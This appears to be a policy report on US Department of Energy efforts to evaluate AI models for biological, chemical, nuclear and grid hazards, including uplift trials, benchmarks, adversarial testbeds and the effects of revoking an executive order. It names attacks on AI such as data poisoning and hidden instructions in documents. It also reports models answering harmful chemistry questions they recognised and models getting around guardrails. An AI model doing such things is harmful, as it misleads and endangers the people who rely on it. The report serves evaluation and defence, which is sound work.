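The participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours. With 640 people, the total would be about 95,000 hours. Paying them $20 an hour would cost $1.9 million, not including the laboratory, staff or supplies.

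Other results from the trial slightly favor the models. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the model group than in the other group. In a combined analysis of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

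Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the model group's trust in AI fell between the second and eighth weeks. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices could not easily spot these errors.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". A fourfold improvement like the one on written questions seems unlikely for hands-on work with mid-2025 models, but a doubling is still possible.

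### How far a trial can reassure anyone

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against relying on tacit knowledge, or skill learned by practice, as a barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success doesn't show how many others would have failed, but it does show that a trial of average volunteers can miss the unusually determined person who matters most. The trial also gives their warning some support, because the researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it.

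A trial of novices also doesn't measure how much a model helps people who already have the skills. OpenAI published *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) on 16 December, a day after the date on the Los Alamos paper. It reported that GPT-5 had proposed changes that made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. OpenAI worked with a private start-up on that evaluation rather than a DOE laboratory.

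The time a trial takes is an even bigger problem, because a company that releases a model every few months can't wait for a trial of each one. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers have released several stronger models since then. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

Romero-Severson and colleagues propose that researchers occasionally run a large trial, perhaps through a consortium, to find the exact steps at which a model helps people. They would then turn those steps into an automated test for every new model. This seems the best plan available, and it would suit DOE, which has the laboratories and the computers. Researchers would need to recheck the automated test against people from time to time, since a new model might help at a step where older ones did not.

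Their advice to choose a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that any uplift stands out, is more debatable. It works well if a model helps a great deal, since a rise in the completion rate from 5 percent to 40 percent would show up with a couple of dozen people in each group. But by the formula above, detecting a rise from 5 percent to 10 percent takes more than 400 people in each group. Researchers who expect a small effect would do better to choose an easier task or to count partial progress, as Los Alamos also recommends.

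### A benchmark for chemistry

The best-documented government test for chemistry is DualChem. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published it on 28 October 2026 with CAISSI, the NIST body that tests models for the government. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions that either an honest chemist or a dangerous one could ask. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them.

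Scale tested more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The test can therefore still measure somewhat stronger models, which the order required of DOE's own tools. Scale also gave questions to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32 percent alone and 48 percent with a model. Much of this apparent uplift of 16 percentage points could have come from copying the model's answers, because the assisted score is close to what an average model gets by itself.

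The models often recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose and then answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that this surprised her most (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). She had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but their refusals didn't follow that pattern. Developers could use this finding to improve guardrails, but they would have to avoid teaching models to refuse honest chemists.

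Scale has kept the questions private, so outsiders can't judge whether they are any good.

There is no public evidence that DOE had a part in DualChem. Sehwag credits CAISSI and unnamed "U.S. Government subject-matter experts" with informing the benchmark's scope and categories. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Neither account mentions DOE. Ten DOE laboratories joined the TRAINS taskforce, so DOE chemists may have been among the unnamed experts, but other agencies on the taskforce also have chemists.

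### What exists only as an announcement

When the US Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of Commerce announced their agreement in 2024, DOE listed classified evaluations of models' chemical and biological risks among its key focus areas. Classified tests are useful even where most of the facts are public, because intelligence agencies may know which methods real groups have tried, and a list of the most important questions could itself guide an attacker.

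Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 then gave DOE, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute 210 days, until 22 May 2025, to draw up a roadmap for classified evaluations of biological threats, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). The roadmap had to cover the scope and priority of the tests and include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of such weapons, so a government laboratory that checks whether a model's dangerous instructions work could appear to be breaking the treaty. None of the three agencies appears to have said whether they finished the roadmap.

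DOE's other laboratories have published little on these hazards. Researchers at Argonne have developed a method for evaluating models as scientific assistants, using multiple-choice questions, open questions, laboratory-style experiments and observation of scientists at work. Los Alamos could use much of this method, but it measures how useful a model is to scientists and does not test for misuse. Neither Livermore nor Pacific Northwest appears to have published a test of a language model for chemical or biological hazards.

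The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos is the only DOE biology evaluation with detailed public results. DOE has published no method or results for chemistry, although Fu told senators that evaluations were under way in both fields.

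## Testing models for risks to critical infrastructure and energy

An AI model can endanger the electricity grid by helping someone attack it, or by being open to manipulation when the grid relies on it. A chatbot that guides an intruder through a power company's network is dangerous even if no power company uses it. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand for electricity couldn't help anyone break into a network, but it puts the grid at risk if operators rely on it and someone can feed it false weather data.

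An evaluator can test a model as a threat by giving it an attacker's task and measuring how far it gets, or how much it helps a person. The evaluator can also test it as a weak point by attacking the model and seeing what goes wrong. A model can be both hard to trick and good at hacking, in which case a utility might reasonably install it but still worry about who else has access to it.

Section 4.1(b) is concerned with hazardous outputs, so it most plainly covers models as threats. DOE could argue for a wider reading, because if a manipulated model outputs an instruction for an operator to shut off a healthy power line, that output is also hazardous. But the order dealt with faulty AI inside utilities separately, in the yearly risk assessments required by section 4.3(a)(i). Most of what DOE has built for the energy sector tests models as weak points.

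### CESER's 2024 assessment

DOE's energy security office, CESER, carried out the first of those yearly assessments. It published a summary on 29 April 2024 (Department of Energy, *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*, 2024). The summary covers benefits as well as risks and groups the risks into four categories. The examples in this table are invented.

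| Risk category | Example | Threat or weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional failure | A demand forecast fails in a heatwave hotter than any in its training data | Weak point, with no attacker needed |
| Attacks on AI | Someone alters the sensor readings a model receives, and it misses a fault | Weak point |
| Hostile use of AI | An intruder uses a model to plan an attack on a utility | Threat |
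| Compromised software supply chain | A utility installs a model that someone tampered with before delivery | Weak point |

The categories are sensible, and CESER deserves credit for including hostile use even though section 4.3(a)(i) was mainly about the dangers of deploying AI. But the assessment is a survey of what could go wrong, and CESER did not test any models for it.

*DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (GAO, 2024) reviewed the risk assessments for all the infrastructure sectors. It found that none fully measured the level of risk, which requires estimating both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Without those estimates, a utility can't tell whether to spend its money protecting its forecasting model or keeping out intruders who use chatbots.

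### The Mjölnir testbed

CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced the Mjölnir AI Testbed on 14 April 2026, almost 21 months after the plan for section 4.1(b) was due. The testbed is named after the hammer of the Norse god Thor, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. It is open to electric utilities, grid operators, companies that sell energy technology or AI, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations".

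A user uploads a model and chooses from a variety of adversarial tests, according to the Department of Energy. DOE has not listed the attacks in its announcement, but researchers commonly study four:

- changing an input slightly so that the model misreads it, as a few stickers on a road sign can confuse a program that recognizes signs;
- tampering with the training data so that the model learns something false;
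- questioning the model until it reveals private information from its training data;
- hiding instructions in a document that a language model will read.

The results show how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when part of the surrounding system has failed or an attacker has gained access. For example, a utility that uses a program to find damaged power lines in photographs would want to know whether someone could make the program overlook a broken insulator, whether it would reveal where the utility's most important lines are, and whether it would still work if half the cameras stopped sending pictures.

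DOE says users can compare models like for like and see which is most robust and "by what margin". This comparison is probably the most useful feature for a utility, because a vendor has an incentive to test its own product with attacks that the product survives.

A utility can upload a model only if it has the model's file, which it often won't have for a large language model. Mjölnir therefore seems best suited to smaller models that a utility or its supplier owns.

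A utility may also hesitate to give a government laboratory a model trained on confidential data about its customers and equipment. DOE's announcement does not state how long Livermore keeps an uploaded model or whether a regulator could demand the results. A utility that fears an embarrassing score might not test its model at all, so DOE would do well to clarify both points publicly.

### Choosing between two models

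Suppose a utility tests two models that sort alarms into real faults and false alarms. Model A is right 98 percent of the time in normal conditions and 61 percent of the time under attack. Model B is right 95 percent of the time in normal conditions and 88 percent under attack. The table shows how each model performs on 10,000 alarms if an attacker interferes with 100 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
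|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,900 normal alarms | 198 | 495 |
| Errors on 100 alarms under attack | 39 | 12 |
| All errors | 237 | 507 |

Model A makes fewer than half as many errors overall. To find where the advantage changes hands, let q be the share of alarms under attack. The average accuracy, in percent, is:

Model A: 98 − 37q

Model B: 95 − 7q

These are equal when 30q = 3, so q = 0.1. Model A will be right more often if an attacker interferes with fewer than one alarm in ten. Few utilities face a rate near that, so a manager who looked only at average accuracy would nearly always choose Model A.

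But an error caused by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary one. In the table, Model A avoids 297 ordinary errors and Model B avoids 27 errors under attack. Since 297 ÷ 27 = 11, Model B is the better choice if an error under attack does more than 11 times as much harm as an ordinary error. If an attacker interferes with only one alarm in a thousand, this threshold rises to 111 times.

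Model A would be better for a job such as forecasting the next day's demand, where the weather data come from several sources, staff check the forecast before anyone acts on it, and a typical error wastes some fuel. Model B would be better for detecting intruders or advising operators which circuits to disconnect. An ordinary error in these jobs might send a technician on a wasted trip, but an attacker could wait for the coldest night of the year and cause an error that leaves a city without heating.

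The utility also shouldn't treat q as fixed, because people who discover that it uses an easily fooled model have more reason to attack it and can repeat any trick that works.

Accuracy under attack is measured only against the attacks that testers tried, so a new attack could reduce Model B's accuracy from 88 percent to 50. The comparison can also be unfair if the testers designed their attacks for Model A and reused them on Model B, which may have different weaknesses. A fairer test would give the same testers the same time with each model and let them adapt their attacks to it. The utility could also ask Model A's supplier to train it on examples of the attacks and then test it again.

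### Who paid for it, and under which policy

Mjölnir is part of CESER's Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems (AI-FORTS) program. The earliest known budget reference to its testbed is in the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (June 2025). DOE requested $21.5 million for research on cybersecurity tools and listed "a dedicated AI testbed" among the projects, so the testbed's share must have been smaller. Work may have begun earlier, since CESER already had $33.5 million for AI in fiscal year 2025.

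When DOE announced Mjölnir, it credited President Trump's AI Action Plan and his Genesis Mission and did not mention Executive Order 14110. But DOE had asked Congress to fund the testbed before either policy existed. The White House published the action plan in July 2025, and Trump launched the Genesis Mission that November. Officials also had little reason in 2026 to credit an order that Trump had revoked. The omission is therefore weak evidence of where the idea came from. CESER had named attacks on AI as a category of risk in 2024, and a testbed is an obvious next step, but no public document shows that DOE began Mjölnir to satisfy section 4.1(b).

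The announcement also mentions $293 million under the Genesis Mission, but that money is for a research competition, not the testbed. The competition covers 26 challenges, one of which includes the cybersecurity of AI tools.

CESER's AI funding has been falling. It was $25.5 million in fiscal year 2026, and DOE requested $17.8 million for 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. In the same document, DOE says AI-FORTS will continue at a "slightly" lower level than in 2025, but the request for all of CESER's AI work is 47 percent lower than in 2025. Either other AI projects will bear most of the cut, or AI-FORTS will be cut by more than "slightly" suggests. DOE still plans to develop more testbeds and bring in more companies to use them, according to the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027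 Congressional Justification*.

The office is also small, and funded 73 federal staff in 2025 and would fund 67 in 2027. At a House hearing, Democrats asked its acting director, Alex Fitzsimmons, about the departure of more than 3,500 people from all of DOE, according to CyberScoop's *CESER chief touts AI projects as congressional Dems point to federal cuts*. He accepted the figure but said he had enough staff to carry out the bills before the committee. Livermore does much of the technical work on the testbeds, so cuts at the laboratory could hurt them more than a few vacancies in Washington. CESER's total funding for Livermore, most of it for other projects, fell from $42.8 million in 2025 to $22.8 million in 2026, and DOE asked for $26.1 million for 2027.

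### A proposed testbed for nuclear security

If guards at a nuclear site rely on AI to watch the fence, a thief may try to fool the AI. The Office of International Nuclear Security, the part of NNSA that helps other countries protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, set up a task force in 2025 to decide what the office should do about AI. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, a white paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025), reports the task force's findings.

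The task force sent a questionnaire to 15 experts at the Oak Ridge, Sandia, Savannah River and Idaho laboratories, and held two discussions with them in August 2025. It did not survey existing testbeds. Most of the experts chose physical security monitoring as a priority, and about as many chose cybersecurity. Many were also worried about insiders. One described the insider threat as among "the most severe concerns to nuclear security globally", and the experts cited the 2014 sabotage of the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium as showing the limits of badge records and security cameras.

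They were much less sure about language models. Some thought the models could summarize incident reports or invent scenarios for exercises, while one saw "no clear use case" for them yet. Several worried that a model would state something false where doing so could cause serious harm.

The paper ends by proposing a "potential" integrated testbed. DOE would use it to evaluate AI in cameras, video analysis and access control by a standard method. Foreign partners could visit to see how the testing works, companies designing new reactors could test their security systems there, and regulators could use it when they review license applications. The proposal includes studying both how well these systems work and how adversaries might misuse them.

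A standard test of several cameras is a sensible idea, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Most of the experts thought that extensive product testing was beyond the office's proper role, and several had concerns about storing other organizations' data. One said the office needed to do some testing to teach others, but without producing "a matrix of acceptable or unacceptable things". A standard test produces that kind of matrix unless the testers keep the results private. Baweja and colleagues suggest that other DOE offices could help, which would reduce the burden but not settle who publishes the scores.

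The testbed was only a proposal in September 2025, with no budget, site or opening date, and DOE does not appear to have announced one since. If DOE built it, it would mostly test AI as a weak point in a site's defenses, so it would do little to show whether a chatbot could help someone plan a theft.

### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

The Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses a tool called Lantern to evaluate attacks on AI models, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. The center's director, Edmon Begoli, said that Lantern would help researchers understand cyberattacks on critical infrastructure quickly and interactively. The team was preparing another tool, Photon, to evaluate large numbers of models, including those in automated systems that protect infrastructure.

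Begoli's main complaint was that people need "months and months" to assess a model that an agency may want to deploy in one month. Oak Ridge's answer is to run the assessments on its supercomputers. This should help more here than with the nuclear questions, because a program can often determine by itself whether an attack made a model misclassify a picture.

The center works with the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its methods could therefore spread well beyond energy, which would fit the order's broad phrase "critical infrastructure". But Begoli said the goal is to understand a model's vulnerabilities so that someone can "safely deploy" it. A tool built for that purpose won't necessarily show whether an attacker could use the model to cause harm.

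### Whether any DOE tool measures help to an attacker

DOE organized its AI-FORTS program around the difference between the two dangers. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes three parts. "Secure AI" covers protecting the AI that energy companies use, and "Secure With AI" covers using AI for defense. "Secure From AI" covers attackers who use AI, and includes developing evaluation and stress-testing methods to anticipate what they might do. That work comes closest to what section 4.1(b) required for energy.

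Stormbreaker, the July 2026 extension of Mjölnir for language models and agents, is the closest known tool. Besides power systems, it covers operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. The Department of Energy says operators can use it to find out how well AI supports defensive tasks or could "be used in offensive or adversarial contexts".

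Stormbreaker can vary the tools a model is given, which is valuable when testing for this hazard. A model may know the terminology of electrical substations but lose track of a long procedure, then do much better with suitable software. Testers who tried the model only without tools could easily conclude that it was harmless.

Stormbreaker measures what an AI system can do, but uplift also depends on what a person could have done without it. Suppose a simulated attack has ten stages and a model completes six. A skilled intruder who can complete nine alone gains little except perhaps some time. A novice who completes one stage alone and seven with the model gains a great deal. DOE would have to test people with and without the model to tell these cases apart, and it has not said that it does. Such tests would matter less for a model that completed all ten stages by itself, since a novice would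 then need hardly any skill.

No publicly documented DOE tool measures how much a model would help a person attack an energy system. DOE has published no results from Stormbreaker, so outsiders don't know whether anyone has used it to test a model as an attacker. The infrastructure tests that the White House announced in July 2024 may have covered whether models help attackers, but neither DOE nor the White House described the tests. Some relevant work may be classified or belong to the National Security Agency.

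Infrastructure outside energy has even less coverage. Stormbreaker could give DOE some information about risks to water treatment plants and factories, because they also use operational technology. Hospitals, banks and telephone networks have different weaknesses, and no known DOE tool evaluates hazards to them.

DOE could use an existing training course to test for uplift. CESER plans to give its CyberStrike course, which prepares people for cyberattacks on operational technology, to at least 200 people in fiscal year 2027. If 180 trainees volunteered, half could try a simulated attack on an isolated practice network with a model's help and half without it. By the formula used for the biology trial, that would be enough people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30 percent to 50 percent.

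The trainees would know more about energy equipment than most outsiders do, so the result would apply best to insiders and well-informed attackers.

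## What the January 2025 revocation ended and what it left standing

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended DOE's duty to build testbeds, but it didn't stop the department from building them. DOE launched Mjölnir and Stormbreaker more than a year later.

### Two orders in the first week

Trump revoked the order on the day he took office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) did this with one line in a list of 78 Biden orders and memoranda, although Axios had once suggested that the order would be much harder to repeal if agencies had already completed most of its tasks.

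The reasons given at the start of Executive Order 14148 concern diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation. AI appears in the order only in the title of Executive Order 14110, one of the 78 documents it revoked. Trump also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under those documents and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it where appropriate.

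Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt only with AI. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, part of an online edition of federal law, reprints it. Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review all actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order and identify any that conflicted with a new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions, or propose doing so.

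Agencies had to act only on measures that the review identified as conflicting with the policy, and only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", so DOE could keep a testing program that didn't conflict. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the instruction more broadly than its text does, as one to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

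The January 2025 order singled out only two documents, both White House budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave the office 60 days to revise them. The wider review had to begin immediately, but it had no end date, and the advisers conducting it didn't have to publish their findings. No public list of those findings is known, and there is no public evidence that they named any DOE evaluation work.

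The advisers probably left it alone, since NNSA kept testing Claude after the revocation, but they could have asked for changes that outsiders never saw.

### Whether the tests were a barrier

In Executive Order 14179, Trump said that some existing AI policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation". He also said that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a concern that has little to do with testing whether a model can help someone build a bomb.

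The complaint about barriers fits other parts of the Biden order better than it fits section 4.1(b). A company could reasonably call the mandatory reports to Commerce a burden, but companies could decline DOE's tests. A developer might still have objected that voluntary tests took up engineers' time, that refusing one looked reckless, and that a worrying result could delay a product.

One argument for keeping the tests is that national security is one of the new policy's three aims. Another is that companies can't do all of this work alone, as OpenAI had acknowledged less than seven weeks before the revocation. Ending the government's tests would have saved such a company very little and left it knowing less about its own product.

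A supporter of the revocation could reply that DOE didn't need an order to do this, because it already had the experts, the legal powers and willing companies. Later events largely support that reply for nuclear weapons, but it is less convincing for chemistry, where DOE had published no method or results even while the order was in force.

The administration's view of AI risk later changed. Klare attributes this partly to evidence of advanced models getting around their guardrails and partly to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in software. He quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying in February 2026 that "the political winds have shifted in our direction".

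### What a president can withdraw

Section 4.1(b) was a president's instruction to the Secretary of Energy, and the next president was free to withdraw it. The revocation ended the department's duty under the order to build and run AI model evaluation tools and testbeds, but it did not remove any that already existed or the staff's knowledge of how to use them.

DOE did the work under existing statutory powers, which Executive Order 14148 expressly leaves intact. The revocation therefore ended DOE's duty to do it, but the department kept its computers, test questions, contracts and trained staff.

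After the revocation, DOE also no longer had to develop guardrails, cover all six hazards, prepare for models somewhat better than current ones, or consult academics and civil society groups.

The revocation also removed a restriction in section 4.1(b), which had allowed DOE to do this work only to guard against the hazards. In its 2025 AI strategy, DOE says that NNSA's nonproliferation models improve its operational work and are also "critical for assessing nuclear-related risks" of outside models. The order would probably have allowed both uses, because preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is a protective purpose. But if a laboratory now wanted to use its hazard tests to improve a model for designing American warheads, section 4.1(b) would no longer prevent this, though other laws and treaties would still apply.

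Losing the duty matters most when staff are scarce. Suppose a laboratory manager has eight engineers who understand power plant control systems, and another program wants all eight. In 2024 she could cite the executive order to keep two of them on AI tests. After the revocation, she could keep them only if her superiors wanted the tests.

Congress could have made the work harder to end by putting it in a statute, but the bill to do so, the Department of Energy AI Act, lapsed seventeen days before the revocation.

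The table shows what happened to the duty and the arrangements around it. A status is "confirmed" if an official document or a direct report shows it, and "inferred" if it follows from other evidence.

| Arrangement | Basis | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in section 4.1(b) | Executive order | Ended on 20 January (confirmed) | Still revoked (confirmed) |
| DOE–Commerce memorandum | Existing statutes | In force (inferred) | In force (inferred), use unknown |
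| National Security Memorandum 25 | Presidential memorandum | In force (inferred) | Rescinded in June (confirmed) |
| TRAINS | Set up by the AI Safety Institute | Active (inferred) | Active in May (confirmed), DOE's current part unknown |
| OpenAI's models at Los Alamos | Agreement with the company | Active (confirmed) | Active in January (confirmed) |
| NNSA's tests of Claude | Agreement with the company | Active in August (confirmed) | Unknown |
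| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | DOE's own organization | Renamed in November (confirmed) | Role in model testing unknown |

### The agreement with Commerce

DOE made its 2024 agreement with Commerce under section 646 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which gives the department general power to make contracts and similar arrangements with public agencies and private organizations. That power is still in use. In a July 2025 order, also reprinted by Counsel Stack, Trump cited the same section when he told the Secretary of Energy to offer federal sites for data centers.

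The agreement's references to the revoked order are out of date, but the departments' power to cooperate never came from that order. Neither department is known to have withdrawn, so the agreement is probably still in force.

It is much less clear whether anyone uses the agreement. It creates no binding obligations, so it could stay in force for years without the two departments meeting. DOE doesn't mention it in the 2025 strategy, where the only plan for working with NIST on measuring AI models comes from a program on the energy efficiency of computing. Each department has also renamed the body that its coordinator led, and neither appears to have announced who coordinates now.

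### National Security Memorandum 25

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 gave NNSA its own duty to develop tests of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. Shaw (2025) noted in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day. Trump left it off the list of 78 presidential actions he revoked and instead told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend by 6 March 2025 which to rescind.

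Trump rescinded more of Biden's directives that month in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Memorandum 25 was apparently not among them, because he rescinded it by name in June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*.

If so, NNSA had a presidential instruction to test models for nuclear risk for more than sixteen months after the Biden order ended. The deadlines for its first evaluation of a frontier model, for the roadmap on biological tests and for the first assessment for the President all fell in that period. The revocation therefore can't explain why DOE has said nothing about those tasks. Officials may have completed them in secret, or may have stopped taking the memorandum seriously once the president who issued it left office.

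The public text of the new memorandum doesn't restore that duty to DOE. It gives the department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. The dangers it lists include distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers. The partnerships "may include" joint red-team exercises, but these could test only whether a model can be stolen, without testing whether its answers pose a nuclear risk.

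Trump also ordered a plan for an AI "test range" for national security uses, which depends on Congress providing the money. DOE is to help draw up the plan, but the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence are responsible for producing standard testing methods for national security.

A classified annex was due in early September 2026 and could contain a nuclear testing task, since it would be a natural place for one. On paper, the agreement with Commerce still gives DOE the lead on nuclear tests.

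### TRAINS and the company partnerships

The AI Safety Institute set up the TRAINS taskforce, so revoking the order did not dissolve it. NIST still described it as active and growing in May 2026. The new memorandum, issued a month later, doesn't mention TRAINS but rescinds "associated guidance" along with Memorandum 25. A taskforce isn't guidance, so TRAINS probably survived, though any instructions to its members based on the old memorandum may not have. It is also unclear how many of the ten DOE laboratories still take part.

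The laboratories' work with AI companies depended even less on the order, because it rests on agreements that both sides wanted. The Los Alamos deal with OpenAI and the nuclear classifier both came after the revocation. DOE also holds "AI Jam Sessions", where laboratory staff try companies' models, some of them before release. The sessions are meant to find research uses for the models, but they also show that companies will give DOE early access without a presidential order.

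In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude threatened this work. Klare reports that the dispute is in court and that many federal agencies still use Claude in some capacity.

The June memorandum would allow testing to continue even if a company lost its other government work. The White House told agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. However, agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". The agency head must report each exception in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. NNSA could presumably use such an exception to keep testing Claude.

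### The office that coordinated the work

The order had required DOE to create the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, so the revocation left the Secretary free to close it. In October 2025, DOE still named the office as one of the leaders of its AI governance, alongside the chief information officer's staff and the chief AI officer.

DOE reorganized on 20 November 2025. FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* reported that the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (OCET) was no longer on the department's chart and suggested that a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum might have taken over some of its functions. DOE didn't answer FedScoop's questions. But a slide in the department's *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025) lists an Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps with the note "OCET renamed". The law firm Holland & Knight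 (2025) and McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*, also describe that office as OCET under a new name.

FedScoop may still have been right about the functions. The budget requests for 2027 suggest that DOE's main AI work now belongs to the other new office:

- DOE asked for $3 million for the renamed office in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The money would pay for coordinating programs on critical and emerging technologies and for writing roadmaps.
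- It asked for $1.2 billion, 400 times as much, in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. That office runs the Genesis Mission and is to work closely with NNSA.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in influence, because the larger sum includes research investments and shared computers, and coordination costs little. Three million dollars would pay for a dozen people at $250,000 each, including overhead. That could be enough to keep track of a few testbeds. But DOE hasn't said whether either office coordinates tests of AI models for hazards.

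Both offices report to the under secretary for science, Darío Gil. His predecessor signed the agreement with Commerce, so Gil could settle the matter by naming a coordinator.

The people who run the tests work elsewhere, and the reorganization affected them less. NNSA and CESER, which runs the energy testbeds, kept their places in the department. DOE moved most of its contracting officers into a central office but exempted NNSA's. The exemption should help with the nuclear tests, since arranging an agreement with an AI company can take longer than the test itself.

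It is unknown whether the 2025 staff cuts affected the evaluators. McKenzie found it unclear whether the reorganization would lead to job losses, and DOE stated in its slides only that details of staff reassignments would follow. The total of more than 3,500 departures is little help, because losing five people could end a program in this specialty. Many of the evaluators work for the contractors that run the laboratories, so a count of federal employees would not include them.

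### DOE's 2025 strategy

The strategy DOE published in October 2025 is the best evidence of what survived the revocation, because DOE wrote it for the new administration. It doesn't mention Executive Order 14110 or TRAINS. But its list of NNSA's recent achievements includes a red-teaming capability for finding out how a model could help a "non-state actor," or a country seeking nuclear weapons, develop one. It also says NNSA has developed methods for testing outside companies' models for nuclear risks.

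This is a clearer account of the nuclear work than the White House gave while the order was in force, and it describes something close to uplift. DOE still doesn't name a model or give a result.

The strategy also covers CESER's testbed at Livermore, which DOE announced as Mjölnir six months later. DOE says the testbed checks whether models have vulnerabilities and are suitable for critical energy uses, which again treats AI as a weak point in the grid. The strategy doesn't describe any tests of outside models for chemical or biological hazards.

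Most of what DOE says about risk concerns its own use of AI. It plans to scrutinize uses that could have catastrophic results more closely than routine ones, and to include "automated and manual guardrails" in its guidance for staff. These measures might keep a DOE employee from relying on a wrong answer about a reactor. The guardrails that Section 4.1(b) called for had a different purpose, which was to keep models from giving outsiders useful information about weapons.

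NNSA's Trust Calibration Maturity Model, a framework for judging how far to trust an AI system, has a similar limitation. It covers performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. An accurate, easy-to-use AI system would do well on several of these, but those qualities would also make it more helpful to someone with bad intentions.

### Old text on new pages

DOE's web pages describe a wider program than the strategy does, but they are weaker evidence. DOE first published its main AI page in November 2024 and last changed it in May 2026. The page now opens with Trump's Genesis Mission, but further down DOE still says it is developing adversarial tests.

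The page also says that this work follows a national strategy set out in "Executive Orders, Management Memos, and National Security Memoranda". That wording fits the Biden documents of 2023 and 2024, whereas Trump calls his version a national security presidential memorandum. Whoever added the Genesis Mission probably left the older passage unchanged. The page's last edit, in 2026, therefore doesn't show that anyone checked whether the tests were still going on.

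DOE's national security page has the same problem. It says the department "coordinates" with other agencies on assessments of chemical and biological threats. The strategy supports what the page says about nuclear tests, but no known DOE document from after the revocation does the same for the chemical and biological assessments. They may have continued, or they may have ended without the page being updated.

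## Which agencies test models in 2026, and DOE's part

By late 2026, a small body at the Department of Commerce handled most of the government's testing agreements with AI companies, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was assigned to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities. DOE still claimed the lead on nuclear-related model tests, but no public order or law required it to test companies' models for hazards.

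### The testing body at Commerce

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that the NIST body, then known as CAISI, lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. CAISI was to work with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, a description that fits DOE. The plan also gave DOE a role in funding AI testbeds, but these were for trying out useful new systems rather than finding hazards.

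On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the action plan and instructions from the commerce secretary. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not been released to the public.

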